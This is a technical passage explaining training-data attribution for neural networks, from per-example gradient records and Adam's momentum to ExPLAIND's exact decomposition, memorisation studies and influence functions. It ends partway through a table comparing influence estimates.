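### Recording every example in a small model

One team kept the full record for a three-layer language model trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. They used plain gradient descent with batches of 20 passages and computed each passage's contribution to the update separately. The record took up about 882 gigabytes, excluding the very large embedding layers, which convert between tokens and internal vectors. The team estimated that a model of GPT-3's size would need 490 exabytes before compression, more than 500 million times as much.

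They had first tried to match each update to its whole batch but found no discernible relationship, so they worked with single passages instead. At each step they kept only the 1,000 largest parameter changes, about 0.13 per cent of the model, and noted the passages responsible. For each neuron, they then looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that had changed it.

One neuron in the last layer had shifted sharply in response to passages containing "war", and another in response to "season", "league" and "game". Neither neuron had unusual activations on these words, so activations alone would not have identified them. To check the link, the team ablated each neuron by setting its weights to zero and recorded which next-word predictions changed.

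For the first neuron, they collected the cases in which the model predicted "war" before or after the ablation, and the prediction changed in 56 per cent of them. In most of the changed cases, the model predicted "war" only after the ablation, so the neuron had been suppressing the word in those contexts. But the rates were similar for two words the method had not flagged for this neuron, "film" (57 per cent) and "brigade" (56 per cent). The sports neuron was no more specific. Predictions of "season" changed in 13.8 per cent of cases, and predictions of the unflagged words "manager" and "forces" changed in about 14 per cent.

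The method linked training passages to 46 neurons across the model. Of these, 23 showed some connection to particular words, or 1.9 per cent of all the neurons the method covered. None of the 23 was in an early layer. Even in the part of the last layer where the method worked best, it had flagged only about 14 per cent of the words whose predictions changed. The team found no interpretable link between passages and attention heads.

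The experiment shows that individual parameter shifts can be traced to the passages that produced them. It gives only weak evidence that these passages gave the neurons their functions. Flagged and unflagged words often changed at similar rates, and the team tuned the word-selection rule by hand after several others had returned only very common or very rare words. They also selected shifts by size, which is a poor guide to contribution.

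### Why Adam breaks the simple split

Plain gradient descent made the bookkeeping easy for this team, because each update was a sum of contributions from that step's passages. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, for which this no longer holds. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, where g is the current batch gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

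Adam then changes the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average m, called momentum, contains gradients from many earlier batches. Dividing by √v gives relatively larger steps to parameters whose gradients are consistently small. Adam also applies a bias correction because both averages start at zero, but this correction matters mainly early in training.

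Take the earlier example with two components, where the probe gradient is (−2, 0.5), the batch gradient is (−0.4, 0.7) and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose that the momentum from earlier steps is (0.3, 0.1), β₁ is 0.9, and the scaling √v + ε is (0.5, 2.0). Ignoring bias correction, the new momentum is

0.9 × (0.3, 0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.4, 0.7) = (0.23, 0.16)

Dividing by the scaling gives (0.46, 0.08), and multiplying by −0.1 gives the update (−0.046, −0.008). The probe loss changes by −2 × (−0.046) + 0.5 × (−0.008) = +0.088. Plain gradient descent on the same batch lowered it by 0.115.

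Because the momentum is a sum, the researcher can split it into a part from this batch and a part from earlier ones, and divide each part by the same scaling:

| Source of the movement | Through a | Through b | Change in probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, current batch | −0.020 | −0.0005 | −0.0205 |
| Example 2, current batch | +0.004 | −0.00125 | +0.00275 |
| All earlier batches | +0.108 | −0.00225 | +0.10575 |
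| Total | +0.092 | −0.004 | +0.088 |

The current batch lowered the probe loss by about 0.018, while earlier batches raised it by about 0.106. The step as a whole therefore raised the loss, and a researcher who credited all of it to the current batch would get the sign of that batch's effect wrong. Example 2 lowered the probe loss slightly under plain gradient descent but raised it under Adam, because Adam's scaling gives more weight to component a, through which this example increases the loss.

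The current batch will keep contributing after this step. If the probe gradient and the scaling stayed the same, its contribution would shrink by a tenth at each step and eventually total about −0.18, ten times its immediate effect. Most of an example's credit can therefore come from steps whose batches did not contain it.

The momentum is easy to divide if someone tracks each example's contribution, but the scaling is harder because it depends on squared gradients. Suppose two examples have gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter. The square of their average is (9 + 1 − 6)/4 = 1, where the −6 is twice the product of the two gradients and belongs to neither example alone. Removing one example would change the scaling and therefore the size of the step that the other produces.

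Deng and colleagues tested how much it matters to account for the optimiser. They trained models with AdamW, removed one example from one step, replayed the rest of the run and recorded the change in the final loss on held-out data. For GPT-2 at the lowest of three learning rates, a formula that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the measured changes, while a formula that followed AdamW's averages reached 0.84. For a small image classifier at a high learning rate, the two correlations were 0.015 and 0.09, so matching the optimiser was not enough to make the scores useful. These correlations test estimates of an example's effect on the end of the run, which is harder to estimate than its share of a single recorded step.

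### Separate momentum and shared scaling

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, also needed to split Adam updates, but to find out why language models learn features that do not help predict the next token. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations at one layer and one text position, found by training a linear probe.

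They split the gradient by the path the training signal takes through the network. The direct component comes from the next-token prediction at the feature's own position and passes through the activations there. The pre-cached component also passes through those activations but comes from predictions at later positions, which can use the feature through attention. All other paths make up the shared component. It can affect the feature because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so learning to compute something at one position can make the model compute it at others.

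Rofin and colleagues separate these components by computing the gradients once as normal and once with the activations at that position held constant, which blocks every path through them. The three components add up exactly to the ordinary gradient.

Their adjustment for Adam gives each component its own running momentum and divides all three momentums by the same scaling, computed from the full gradient. The three updates add up exactly to Adam's step. The same method works for examples instead of paths, as in the table above. AdamW would need one more entry for weight decay, which no example causes.

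However, the shared scaling is a convention. If one component had been missing from training, the scaling and the steps from the other two would have been different.

The method also needs two training runs. The first produces the finished model, from which the researchers obtain the feature directions. The second repeats the first with the same initial parameters, data order and random seed. At every step of the second run, they measure how far each component moves the feature towards its value in the finished model. Their probe function is the mismatch between the feature's current value and that final value, so they can't define it until the first run is over. The split of each step is exact, but adding up the contributions across the run relies on the first-order approximation.

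Rofin and colleagues tried this on transformers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which learn to represent the state of the board. For pieces that affect which moves are legal next, the direct component made a clearly positive contribution, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.85 to 12.38 in the method's own units. For pieces that don't, the interval was −4.69 to 2.74, so there was no sign of a direct effect. The model still learned to represent these pieces, through the shared component (2.93 to 9.91) and the pre-cached one (0.55 to 3.05). These results come from a single training run and the 16 central squares of the board.

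The experiment closest to induction heads used an artificial task. The first half of each sequence was random, and the second half was drawn from the tokens that had most often followed "A". To solve this task, a two-layer model must mark the positions preceded by "A" and then attend to them, much as an induction head relies on a previous-token head. The mark is useless for predicting the next random token. When Rofin and colleagues blocked all gradients from later positions, the models could not learn the task. This result is stronger evidence than any division of credit because the experiment changed training itself. It suggests that a previous-token head may get much of its training signal from predictions later in the passage, although nobody has shown this for a full-scale language model.

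They also trained small models on children's stories. Blocking the gradients from later positions raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but linear probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with or without the blocking. A token's position in the story was the feature that depended most on pre-cached gradients, and that dependence appeared only partway through training.

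Retraining Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, would have taken too much compute. Rofin and colleagues instead removed features from the finished model and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were more often related to code or text structure. Rofin and colleagues state that this analysis describes the region around the final model, not the training path.

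### Saving the optimiser's state

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, so it is better to record the necessary information the first time. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that does this for large language models. The library works with an existing training program, without changes to its code, by attaching hooks, which are small pieces of code that run whenever a layer processes data.

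For an ordinary layer, the hooks save the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Multiplying the two at each token and adding the results over a passage gives the exact gradient for the layer's weights, so the library often doesn't need to store that gradient in full. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but the two saved parts for a 128-token passage contain about 1 million numbers. The library labels each record with a code derived from the passage's content and with the step that used it, so each gradient can still be matched to its passage after the data is shuffled.

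The optimiser's averages need separate treatment because they change at every step. The library can save them just before and just after an update, and the batch gradient then follows by simple algebra:

g = (m after − β₁ × m before) / (1 − β₁)

In the worked example, this is ((0.23, 0.16) − 0.9 × (0.3, 0.1)) / 0.1, which gives back (−0.4, 0.7). The researcher can therefore check whether the recorded examples account for the batch gradient the optimiser used.

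Saving every average for every parameter would still take a lot of space. Many attribution methods compress gradients by randomly mixing all the entries together, but Adam scales each parameter separately, and that scaling can't be applied correctly after mixing. Liu and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the entries unmixed. This also shows which parameter, and so which layer, each entry belongs to.

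The library can also calculate the direction Adam would have moved if the batch had contained only one given example. This direction includes all the old momentum, so it is not the example's share of the real update. If the scaling stays at (0.5, 2.0), a step on example 1 alone would have raised the probe loss by about 0.065, even though its gradient contributed a decrease of 0.0205. Such directions can be useful for selecting training data, but they are misleading as an account of what happened in a run.

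To test the scores, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one passage. Scores computed from the full recorded gradients with Deng and colleagues' AdamW formula had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes in loss. However, the run lasted only 16 steps, with batches of 32, and the test again covered only prediction loss.

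### Updates that later training erases

Even a perfect record of shares can be misleading about the finished model, because later updates may remove what the model learned from an earlier one. TracIn gives an example credit only at the steps that used it, so when this happens the example keeps all its credit, and the removal is attributed to the examples in the later batches.

Suppose a rare passage lowers the probe loss by 0.10 each time it appears, and ordinary text raises it by 0.099 before the next appearance. After 100 appearances, the probe loss has fallen by only 0.1, but the rare passage has a total credit of 10. The ordinary text has a total of −9.9, spread over so many examples that each looks unimportant. These sums are correct, but someone reading a list of the most helpful examples would think the model had learned the passage very well.

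To find out how much of a change survives, a researcher has to follow it through the later steps. Under plain gradient descent, each step multiplies a small displacement of the parameters by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the batch loss. With one parameter, a second derivative of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.8, and about 1 per cent of the displacement remains after 20 steps. In directions where the loss is flat, the factor is close to 1 and the change persists. Deng and colleagues found that estimates of this kind become less accurate as the learning rate and the number of remaining steps increase, so they are least reliable for the early updates of a long run.

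Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied erasure directly in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, starting with small networks learning 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others. In theory, a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones, where usefulness is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. A narrow network has no spare capacity, so gradients from the common tasks overwrite any parameters that a rare task has briefly used. A wider network can fit the common tasks so well that their gradients become too weak to erase the rare features.

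To test this, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned the rare task after each of these batches and forgot it before the next. Wider networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed the ordinary text with artificial tasks that the models could not have encountered elsewhere. In one task, the model had to predict a label for a pair of tokens, and the label depended on the tokens' positions in a hidden ordering. Larger models learned this task from less frequent examples than smaller ones did, and they did better on pairs held out from training.

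They also varied the spacing while keeping the overall frequency constant, with one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models learned the task less well with long gaps. Forgetting between exposures could explain this. But wider spacing also put more task examples into a single update, and an optimiser like Adam partly cancels out a sudden large gradient by dividing by recent gradient size. A model may therefore learn less from a hundred examples at once than from a hundred separate ones, even if it forgets nothing.

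Huang and colleagues also analyzed first-layer neurons that were important for the task. They used all 10,000 possible task examples as a probe set to find the task's gradient direction, then split each batch gradient into the parts from the inserted task and from ordinary text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text was almost unrelated to the task direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.0001 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. They interpret this as interference.

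The interpretation is plausible but incomplete. If 0.10 is a signed average, ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task on average, and only the batches with negative values would have erased anything. Cosine similarity also ignores gradient length, even though, in the theory, large models are protected because the gradients from common tasks become weak. The analysis uses gradients rather than the optimiser's actual updates, so it can't total the gains and losses between exposures as LCA would. For now, the experiments on spacing and model size are better evidence of forgetting than the gradient comparison. Huang and colleagues describe their language-model results as supporting evidence, and they did not test larger models or much longer training.

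Rare tasks also show the risk of replacing the real batches with fresh samples from the same data. The rarest tasks in these experiments appeared about once every ten batches, so most fresh batches would contain no examples of them. The table below compares this substitution with using checkpoint gradients and using a probe set.

| Used in place of the recorded batches | What is lost | Strongest claim that remains |
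|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the training examples at saved checkpoints, as in TracInCP | The step at which the model saw each example, the rest of its batch, the momentum and scaling at that step, and any learning or forgetting between checkpoints | Training on this example at these checkpoints would have pushed the probe function in this direction |
| Gradients of fresh samples from the same data | The identity of the real examples, the chance make-up of each batch, and most rare material | Data of this kind tend to push the component in this direction at this point in training |
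| Gradients of a probe set, multiplied by the recorded update | All information about which examples produced the update | This component's movement changed the measured behaviour by about this much at this step |
| Gradients of a probe set alone | The examples and also the update itself | The measured behaviour would respond if this component's parameters moved |

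## Exact accounting along the whole training path

The first-order shares divide a change among parameters and training examples at once, but their errors can build up over a training run. ExPLAIND's array avoids this because its entries and the weight-decay term add up exactly to the change in the network's output. The result grew out of work on kernel machines, older models that predict by comparing a new input with stored training examples.

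### From path kernels to exact steps

A kernel machine computes its output for an input x as

y(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), summed over the training examples xᵢ

Here the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, aᵢ is the weight of example i, and b is a constant. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) showed that any differentiable model trained by gradient descent has an output of roughly this form.

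His argument assumes infinitely small steps. As the parameters move, the output for x changes at a rate equal to its gradient multiplied by their velocity. Under gradient descent, the velocity is minus the sum of the per-example loss gradients. By the chain rule, each loss gradient is the gradient of the model's output for xᵢ multiplied by L′ᵢ, the rate at which the loss on xᵢ changes with that output. This gives

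dy(x)/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ × [∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)]

Adding this up along the path gives the initial output plus one contribution from each training example. The path kernel is the bracketed dot product summed over the path. It is large when parameter changes that raise the output for one input also tend to raise it for the other.

Domingos concluded that a network's weights are effectively "a superposition of the training examples", and he doubted that deep learning discovers new representations. The formula does not establish the second claim, because the path kernel depends on the parameters' path during training and so includes anything the network learned about representing its inputs. In an ordinary kernel machine, the designer usually fixes the kernel in advance or tunes it within a chosen family. Domingos also notes that the weights aᵢ depend on the input x, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine.

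Real optimisers take finite steps, which a smooth path only approximates. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this approximation. Its formula holds the training gradient fixed during each step, because the optimiser computes that gradient only once, at the start. The gradient for the measured input changes as the parameters move, so the formula averages it over the straight line between the old and new parameters.

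The averaging matters in practice. Bell and colleagues compared the sum of contributions with the predictions of a small network that classified handwritten digits. The match was poor with one gradient measurement per step, as in earlier path-kernel work, but close with 200.

Later formulas extend path kernels further. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a formula for the expected output of training with random batches, with weights that depend on the optimiser. Because the expectation averages over the batches that could have been drawn, it does not describe one recorded run. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds terms for how curvature changes each example's contribution, which first-order path kernels leave out.

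### The theorem for AdamW

Bell and colleagues worked with plain gradient descent on the full training set. ExPLAIND, the method of Eichin and colleagues, extends their result to AdamW, including small batches, changing learning rates, momentum and weight decay. In the notation of the earlier sections, with F as the measured quantity, the theorem is

F(θ_T) = F(θ₀) − Σₜ Σ_z Gₜ · uₜ(z) − Σₜ Gₜ · rₜ

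where t runs over the training steps and z over the training examples.

Gₜ is the gradient of F averaged along the straight line from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. It measures how sensitive F was to each parameter during the step.

uₜ(z) is the part of the step that comes from example z. It adds up the gradients that z produced each time it appeared in a batch, up to and including step t:

uₜ(z) = Σᵢ cₜ,ᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z) / (√vₜ + ε), summed over the steps i ≤ t that used z

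The coefficient cₜ,ᵢ contains the learning rate at step t, the example's weight in its batch, Adam's bias correction and the momentum factor (1 − β₁)β₁^(t−i), which shrinks as the gradient gets older. The denominator is Adam's scaling at step t, using the updated running average. In the worked Adam example, a single row held the effect of all earlier batches. This formula divides that effect among the training examples responsible.

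rₜ is the weight-decay term, ηₜλθₜ, where λ sets the strength of the decay.

Each dot product is a sum over parameters, so every contribution also splits by parameter. F can be any differentiable quantity, such as an output, a loss, the gap between two outputs or an activation inside the network. In a study of induction heads, F could be a head's attention to the correct earlier position.

### An exact total can have several exact splits

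Bell and colleagues point out that paths other than a straight line between two sets of parameters are also valid. As with LCA, another path gives the same total but can split it differently. In the earlier case of F = −ab, if one training example pushed only a and another pushed only b, the credit each example gets would also depend on the path.

The theorem also treats Adam's scaling as given, as Rofin and colleagues did. Suppose an example has a gradient of 0.5 for some parameter, the scaling is 0.5 and β₁ is 0.9. Ignoring the learning rate and bias correction, the example moves the parameter by 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.1 at this step and would move it by 0.09 at the next if the scaling stayed the same. If a different example with a very large gradient doubles the scaling, the movement at the next step is 0.045. The account attributes this 0.045 to the original example, although the other example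 caused the reduction.

The sum is therefore exact, while an individual entry is exact only under these conventions, which are reasonable but not mathematically required.

### Numerical checks and pruning

The theorem is an identity, so experiments can only check whether the code and the averaging are accurate enough. Eichin and colleagues added up the contributions for three small networks and counted how often the total gave the same decision as the network.

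| Network and task | Optimiser | Agreement with 10 gradient measurements per step | Agreement with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs of cats and dogs | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| Transformer, modular addition | AdamW | 0.748 | 1.0 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | AdamW | 0.998 | 1.0 |

With 100 measurements, the output probabilities also matched almost perfectly. The Transformer's poor result with 10 measurements suggests that the gradient of its output changed a lot within single steps, so anyone using the method on a new model should repeat this check. The digit network was an easy case because it trained for only 20 updates. As with LCA, errors that cancel between parameters or examples would not show up in the total.

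A pruning test gives some evidence about the parameter scores themselves. Eichin and colleagues ranked the digit network's parameters by their total contribution and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero, leaving the output layer intact. They removed between 70 and 99 per cent of the parameters and did not retrain the network. Its accuracy was comparable to that of an established method that removes small weights and retrains after each round, and its output probabilities stayed closer to the original network's.

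This shows that the scores identify a set of parameters that can largely sustain the network's behaviour. It doesn't directly test what each parameter's training contributed, because the scores measure the effect of moving a parameter from its starting value, while pruning sets the parameter to zero and so removes the starting value too. It also doesn't test the split among examples.

### Modular addition

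The main case study concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Eichin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 4,000 sums for training and 2,000 others for testing. Training accuracy was nearly perfect by about step 800, while test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100 per cent at step 1,939.

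Earlier work had divided this process into memorisation, the formation of a general circuit, and a clean-up in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. Eichin and colleagues added up their scores by layer and over time. During memorisation, the largest contributions came from the decoder, the final layer that turns internal vectors into answers. Contributions from the attention and linear layers between the embedding and the decoder peaked next, and then the decoder's peaked again. The input embedding became important only after that, and its contribution kept rising slightly while those of the other layers declined. In the last phase, weight decay contributed more than the training data. They inferred that the middle layers had formed a general representation of the sums, and that the embedding and decoder then adjusted to fit it.

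The layer curves use absolute values, so positive and negative effects on different answers don't cancel. They show when a layer's movement strongly affected the outputs, but not whether it improved the answers.

The scores can also be split by example. Eichin and colleagues measured how similar the contribution patterns of different test sums were. Late in training, the similarity followed a wave that repeated every 113, so sums with the same remainder had similar patterns. In a regression on waves of many lengths, the coefficient for this wave was 0.112 and the next largest was 0.008. This fits earlier evidence that the network solves the task with sines and cosines.

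To test the idea about the middle layers, they transplanted the attention layer and the first linear layer from the finished network into a new network whose other layers were randomly initialised, then trained it. The new network generalised within about 200 steps and skipped the usual memorisation phase. Transplanting the attention layer alone had the same effect. Layers taken from step 1,539, before the original network had finished learning, also led to rapid generalisation, although final accuracy was slightly lower.

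They also tried the reverse, putting the finished network's embedding, second linear layer and decoder into earlier checkpoints. This raised test accuracy by more than 15 per cent, whereas other combinations of layers lowered it.

The transplants show that the trained attention layer is enough to make the rest of the network learn the general solution quickly. The swaps show that earlier middle layers could already support better answers when combined with suitable outer layers. Together, these experiments are good evidence for the proposed account of the last phase. Only the scores support the claims about the order in which the layers became important and the growing role of weight decay. Neither experiment changed the weight decay or tested which training examples built the middle layers.

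The scores were still useful for choosing which layers to transplant, but the same transplants would support the same causal conclusion without the scores.

### Simulated steps in a language model

For large models, researchers rarely have the parameters from every step. Eichin and colleagues studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model, using 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training. At each checkpoint, they drew a new batch of 3,072 sequences with the same mix of languages as the real training batches, simulated one update, and split the resulting change in loss on a separate unseen batch.

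The average change was −6.05 × 10⁻⁴, and the sum of the contributions reproduced it with an average error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, or less than 0.01 per cent. Early on, most of the improvement came from the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, first from those near the input and then from those near the output. Around step 60,000, the attention layers and the layers nearer the middle and the input began to account for more of it.

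The small error shows that the calculation is accurate for the simulated steps, but not that the real batches had the same effects. The identity holds for any step, so the contributions would still have added up to the change in loss if the researchers had drawn a batch of random characters. Both numbers in the comparison come from the same simulated update, and the real batches affect them only through the checkpoint and any optimiser state saved with it.

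The real steps may have differed from the simulated ones, but there are two reasons to expect them to be similar at the level of whole layers. Each batch contained over 12 million tokens, so two batches with the same mix should have similar average gradients. The contributions also changed smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, which would be surprising if each simulated step depended heavily on the sample. The case is much weaker for rare material and short events, as it is whenever fresh samples are used at sparse checkpoints.

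Momentum also limits the results. A saved optimiser state contains the total of many earlier gradients but doesn't record which example produced which part. Eichin and colleagues therefore scored momentum separately and found that its contribution kept switching between positive and negative. The shift from MLP to attention layers reflects the direct effect of the new batches, which is only part of what moves the parameters in an AdamW step.

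They justify using so few steps partly with an experiment on handwritten digits, in which the sum remained accurate after they dropped 40 per cent of the steps. But that run had about 100 steps, and they dropped the ones that had changed the loss least. EuroLLM's 4 trillion training tokens would take roughly 300,000 steps at its batch size, and the analysis covers 37. A better test would check, layer by layer, whether the simulated updates point in the same direction as the real difference between neighbouring checkpoints.

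### Memorised passages

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, applied the method to text that Pythia models have memorised. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Because the published checkpoints include no optimiser states, they simulated training steps without momentum and with an estimate of Adam's scaling. They also inserted each passage into the simulated batch at every checkpoint, so the scores estimate the effect it would have had at that checkpoint, regardless of where it appeared in the real run.

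To interpret the contributions, they wrote each one as a product of three quantities:

−(length of Gₜ) × (length of the update part) × (cosine of the angle between them)

The cosine shows whether an update pushed in the direction that would help the model predict the passage. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a passage's own update had an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorised passages, and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorised. Updates from other text tended to push against the frequent memorised passages but not the rare ones. This might explain why some passages must be repeated in training for the model to retain them.

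The ablations that followed show why contributions need checking. The parameters with the largest contributions were mostly in the input embeddings. Setting those to zero stopped the recitation only by damaging the model's predictions overall, so Eichin and colleagues concluded that the embedding scores were an artefact of training and left the embeddings out. Setting the top 0.02 per cent of the remaining parameters to zero almost eliminated recitation, even when the scores came only from the first 2,000 steps. With scores from later in training, 0.002 per cent was enough, and the loss on other passages rose by less than 0.1.

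A large contribution was thus misleading in one part of the network and useful in another, and the researchers could not have distinguished the two cases by the scores alone. The successful ablation shows that reciting the 64 passages tested depends on the chosen parameters. But the researchers used the same passages to choose those parameters, so they would need to test passages not used in the selection to learn whether other memorised text also depends on them.

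### Why exact addition is not causation

A training example's exact contribution can be very different from the effect of removing it. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is also its output and starts at 0. Two identical examples each have the loss ½(θ − 1)², and the model trains on one after the other with a learning rate of 1. The first example has a gradient of −1 and moves θ from 0 to 1. The second then has a gradient of zero and leaves θ unchanged. The exact account attributes the whole change to the first example. Without it, the second would have moved θ from 0 to 1, and the finished model would have been the same.

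The account correctly describes the steps the optimiser took, but predicting the effect of removing training data requires working out how all the later steps would have changed. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) notes that scores that sum gradient products along a path omit these later changes. To include them for AdamW, Deng and colleagues apply their hypothetical change to the batch gradient rather than directly to the parameters, and follow its effect to the end of the run.

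Eichin and colleagues call ExPLAIND's scores "inherently statistical and not causal" and warn against reading them causally. They nevertheless tested how well the data scores predict the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data. For the photographs of cats and dogs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.06 for ExPLAIND, compared with 0.05 for TracIn and 0.05 for TRAK, which was designed to predict such changes. For handwritten digits, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn. TRAK did better than both, except when retraining left out only 0.1 per cent of the data, where ExPLAIND did best.

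Correlations of 0.05 and 0.06 are so low that the photograph results are weak evidence about which method is best. They do show that making the sum exact barely improved predictions of counterfactuals. Eichin and colleagues point out that their scores describe one specific run, not an average one. That is a fair defence of using the scores to describe the run, but they are too unreliable for a developer deciding which data to remove.

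### Cost

The full set of contributions has one entry for every step, parameter, training example and output. The modular-addition network has only about 100,000 parameters, but based on the sizes Eichin and colleagues give, storing every entry for a single test sum would take nearly 90 trillion numbers. The program instead adds entries together as it runs and keeps only the totals of interest.

The calculation is also slow, because it needs up to 100 gradient measurements for each input at every step. Eichin and colleagues say it often takes about as much compute as a training run. It took more in their own small experiments, where training and retraining the models took less than 5 hours on part of an A100 processor and one full analysis took about 20 hours on a newer H200. The simulated steps used for EuroLLM needed much less compute, about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100.

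Summing the training gradients before multiplying them by Gₜ gives the same total for each layer with a fraction of the computation, but it loses the contributions of individual examples. The EuroLLM analysis summed the gradients first, so it can show which layers improved the loss but not which of the sampled sequences were responsible.

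## Influence functions aimed at a single component

Influence functions estimate how a network would have turned out with different training data, without retraining it. Even an exact account of the original training run doesn't show this. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model, and Koh and Liang first applied them to machine learning in 2017. Newer versions estimate the effect of training data on a single attention head, or on one direction in a model's activations.

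### Upweighting one example

Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise R(θ), the average loss over N training examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εℓ(θ, z) instead. The minimum moves by some amount Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(θ* + Δ, z) = 0

If Δ is small, ∇R(θ* + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ*) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R. The term ∇R(θ*) is zero because θ* was the original minimum. In the second term, Δ changes the gradient only slightly, and ε makes that change smaller still, so it can be ignored. This leaves

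Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, z)

Multiplying by the gradient of the probe function F and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on F:

I(z, F) = −∇F(θ*) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, z)

If F is a loss, a negative influence means that extra weight on z would lower the loss. Multiplying the influence by −1/N gives an estimate of the effect of removing z.

Apart from H⁻¹, this is the same product of two gradients as in TracIn, with the sign reversed. The inverse Hessian accounts for how far an example's push moves the minimum, which is less in directions where the loss curves steeply than in flat ones. A curvature of 4 multiplies the push by 0.25, and a curvature of 0.1 multiplies it by 10.

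Including H⁻¹ can change which examples look important. The earlier probe gradient was (−2, 0.5), and the two examples had gradients (−1, 0.4) and (0.2, 1.0). We assume here that the examples belong to a large training set whose gradients cancel at the optimum. Without H⁻¹, their scores are −2.2 and −0.1. If the curvature is 4 for component a and 0.1 for component b, with no interaction between them, the scores become −2.5 and −4.9. The second example becomes more influential because its gradient is mostly in b, where the loss is nearly flat.

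Influence functions also score duplicates differently from an exact account. In the earlier case of two identical examples, the exact account assigned all the credit to whichever came first. Influence functions assign zero to both, because both have a gradient of zero at the optimum. That score is correct for removing either one alone, but someone who deleted both because of their scores would lose everything the model had learned from them.

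### Approximating the curvature

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, so most large-scale methods approximate it. One widely used approximation is eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

EK-FAC treats each layer separately. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient for the weights is the product of x and the gradient g at the layer's output. If x and g were statistically independent, the layer's curvature matrix would factor into two much smaller matrices, the average of xxᵀ and the average of ggᵀ. Inverting these two separately would give the inverse of the full matrix. In the example, each has 4,096 rows and columns. Because independence is often a poor assumption, EK-FAC uses the two matrices only to find the main directions of curvature. It then estimates the amount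 of curvature in each direction from real per-example gradients.

Two further changes ensure that the inverse exists. The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. With standard losses, the resulting curvature is never negative. Damping then adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this damped Gauss–Newton matrix for language models.

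Damping has the most effect in flat directions. With λ = 0.1, the factor for component b falls from 10 to 5, while the factor for a barely changes. The choice of λ can therefore affect the ranking of examples.

### The question the estimate answers

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and that no other minimum fits equally well. Deep networks usually violate all three assumptions because developers stop training before the gradient reaches zero, the loss is flat in some directions, and many parameter settings fit the data about equally well. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is undefined under these conditions.

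Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified five reasons why influence estimates differ from the results of retraining without an example:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters and may reach a different minimum, whereas the estimate describes a small move from the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the parameters closer to their current values than retraining would.
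- If the model had not converged, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The estimate assumes that the parameters respond in a straight line.
- The calculation of H⁻¹ is only approximate.

In their networks, the first three differences were much larger than the last two, so they defined another target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, a researcher starts from the trained model and makes it fit z slightly less well, while penalising changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data. The trained model is already the optimum of this objective before the weight on z is reduced, so the definition applies even if training stopped early.

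The table below gives the correlations between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
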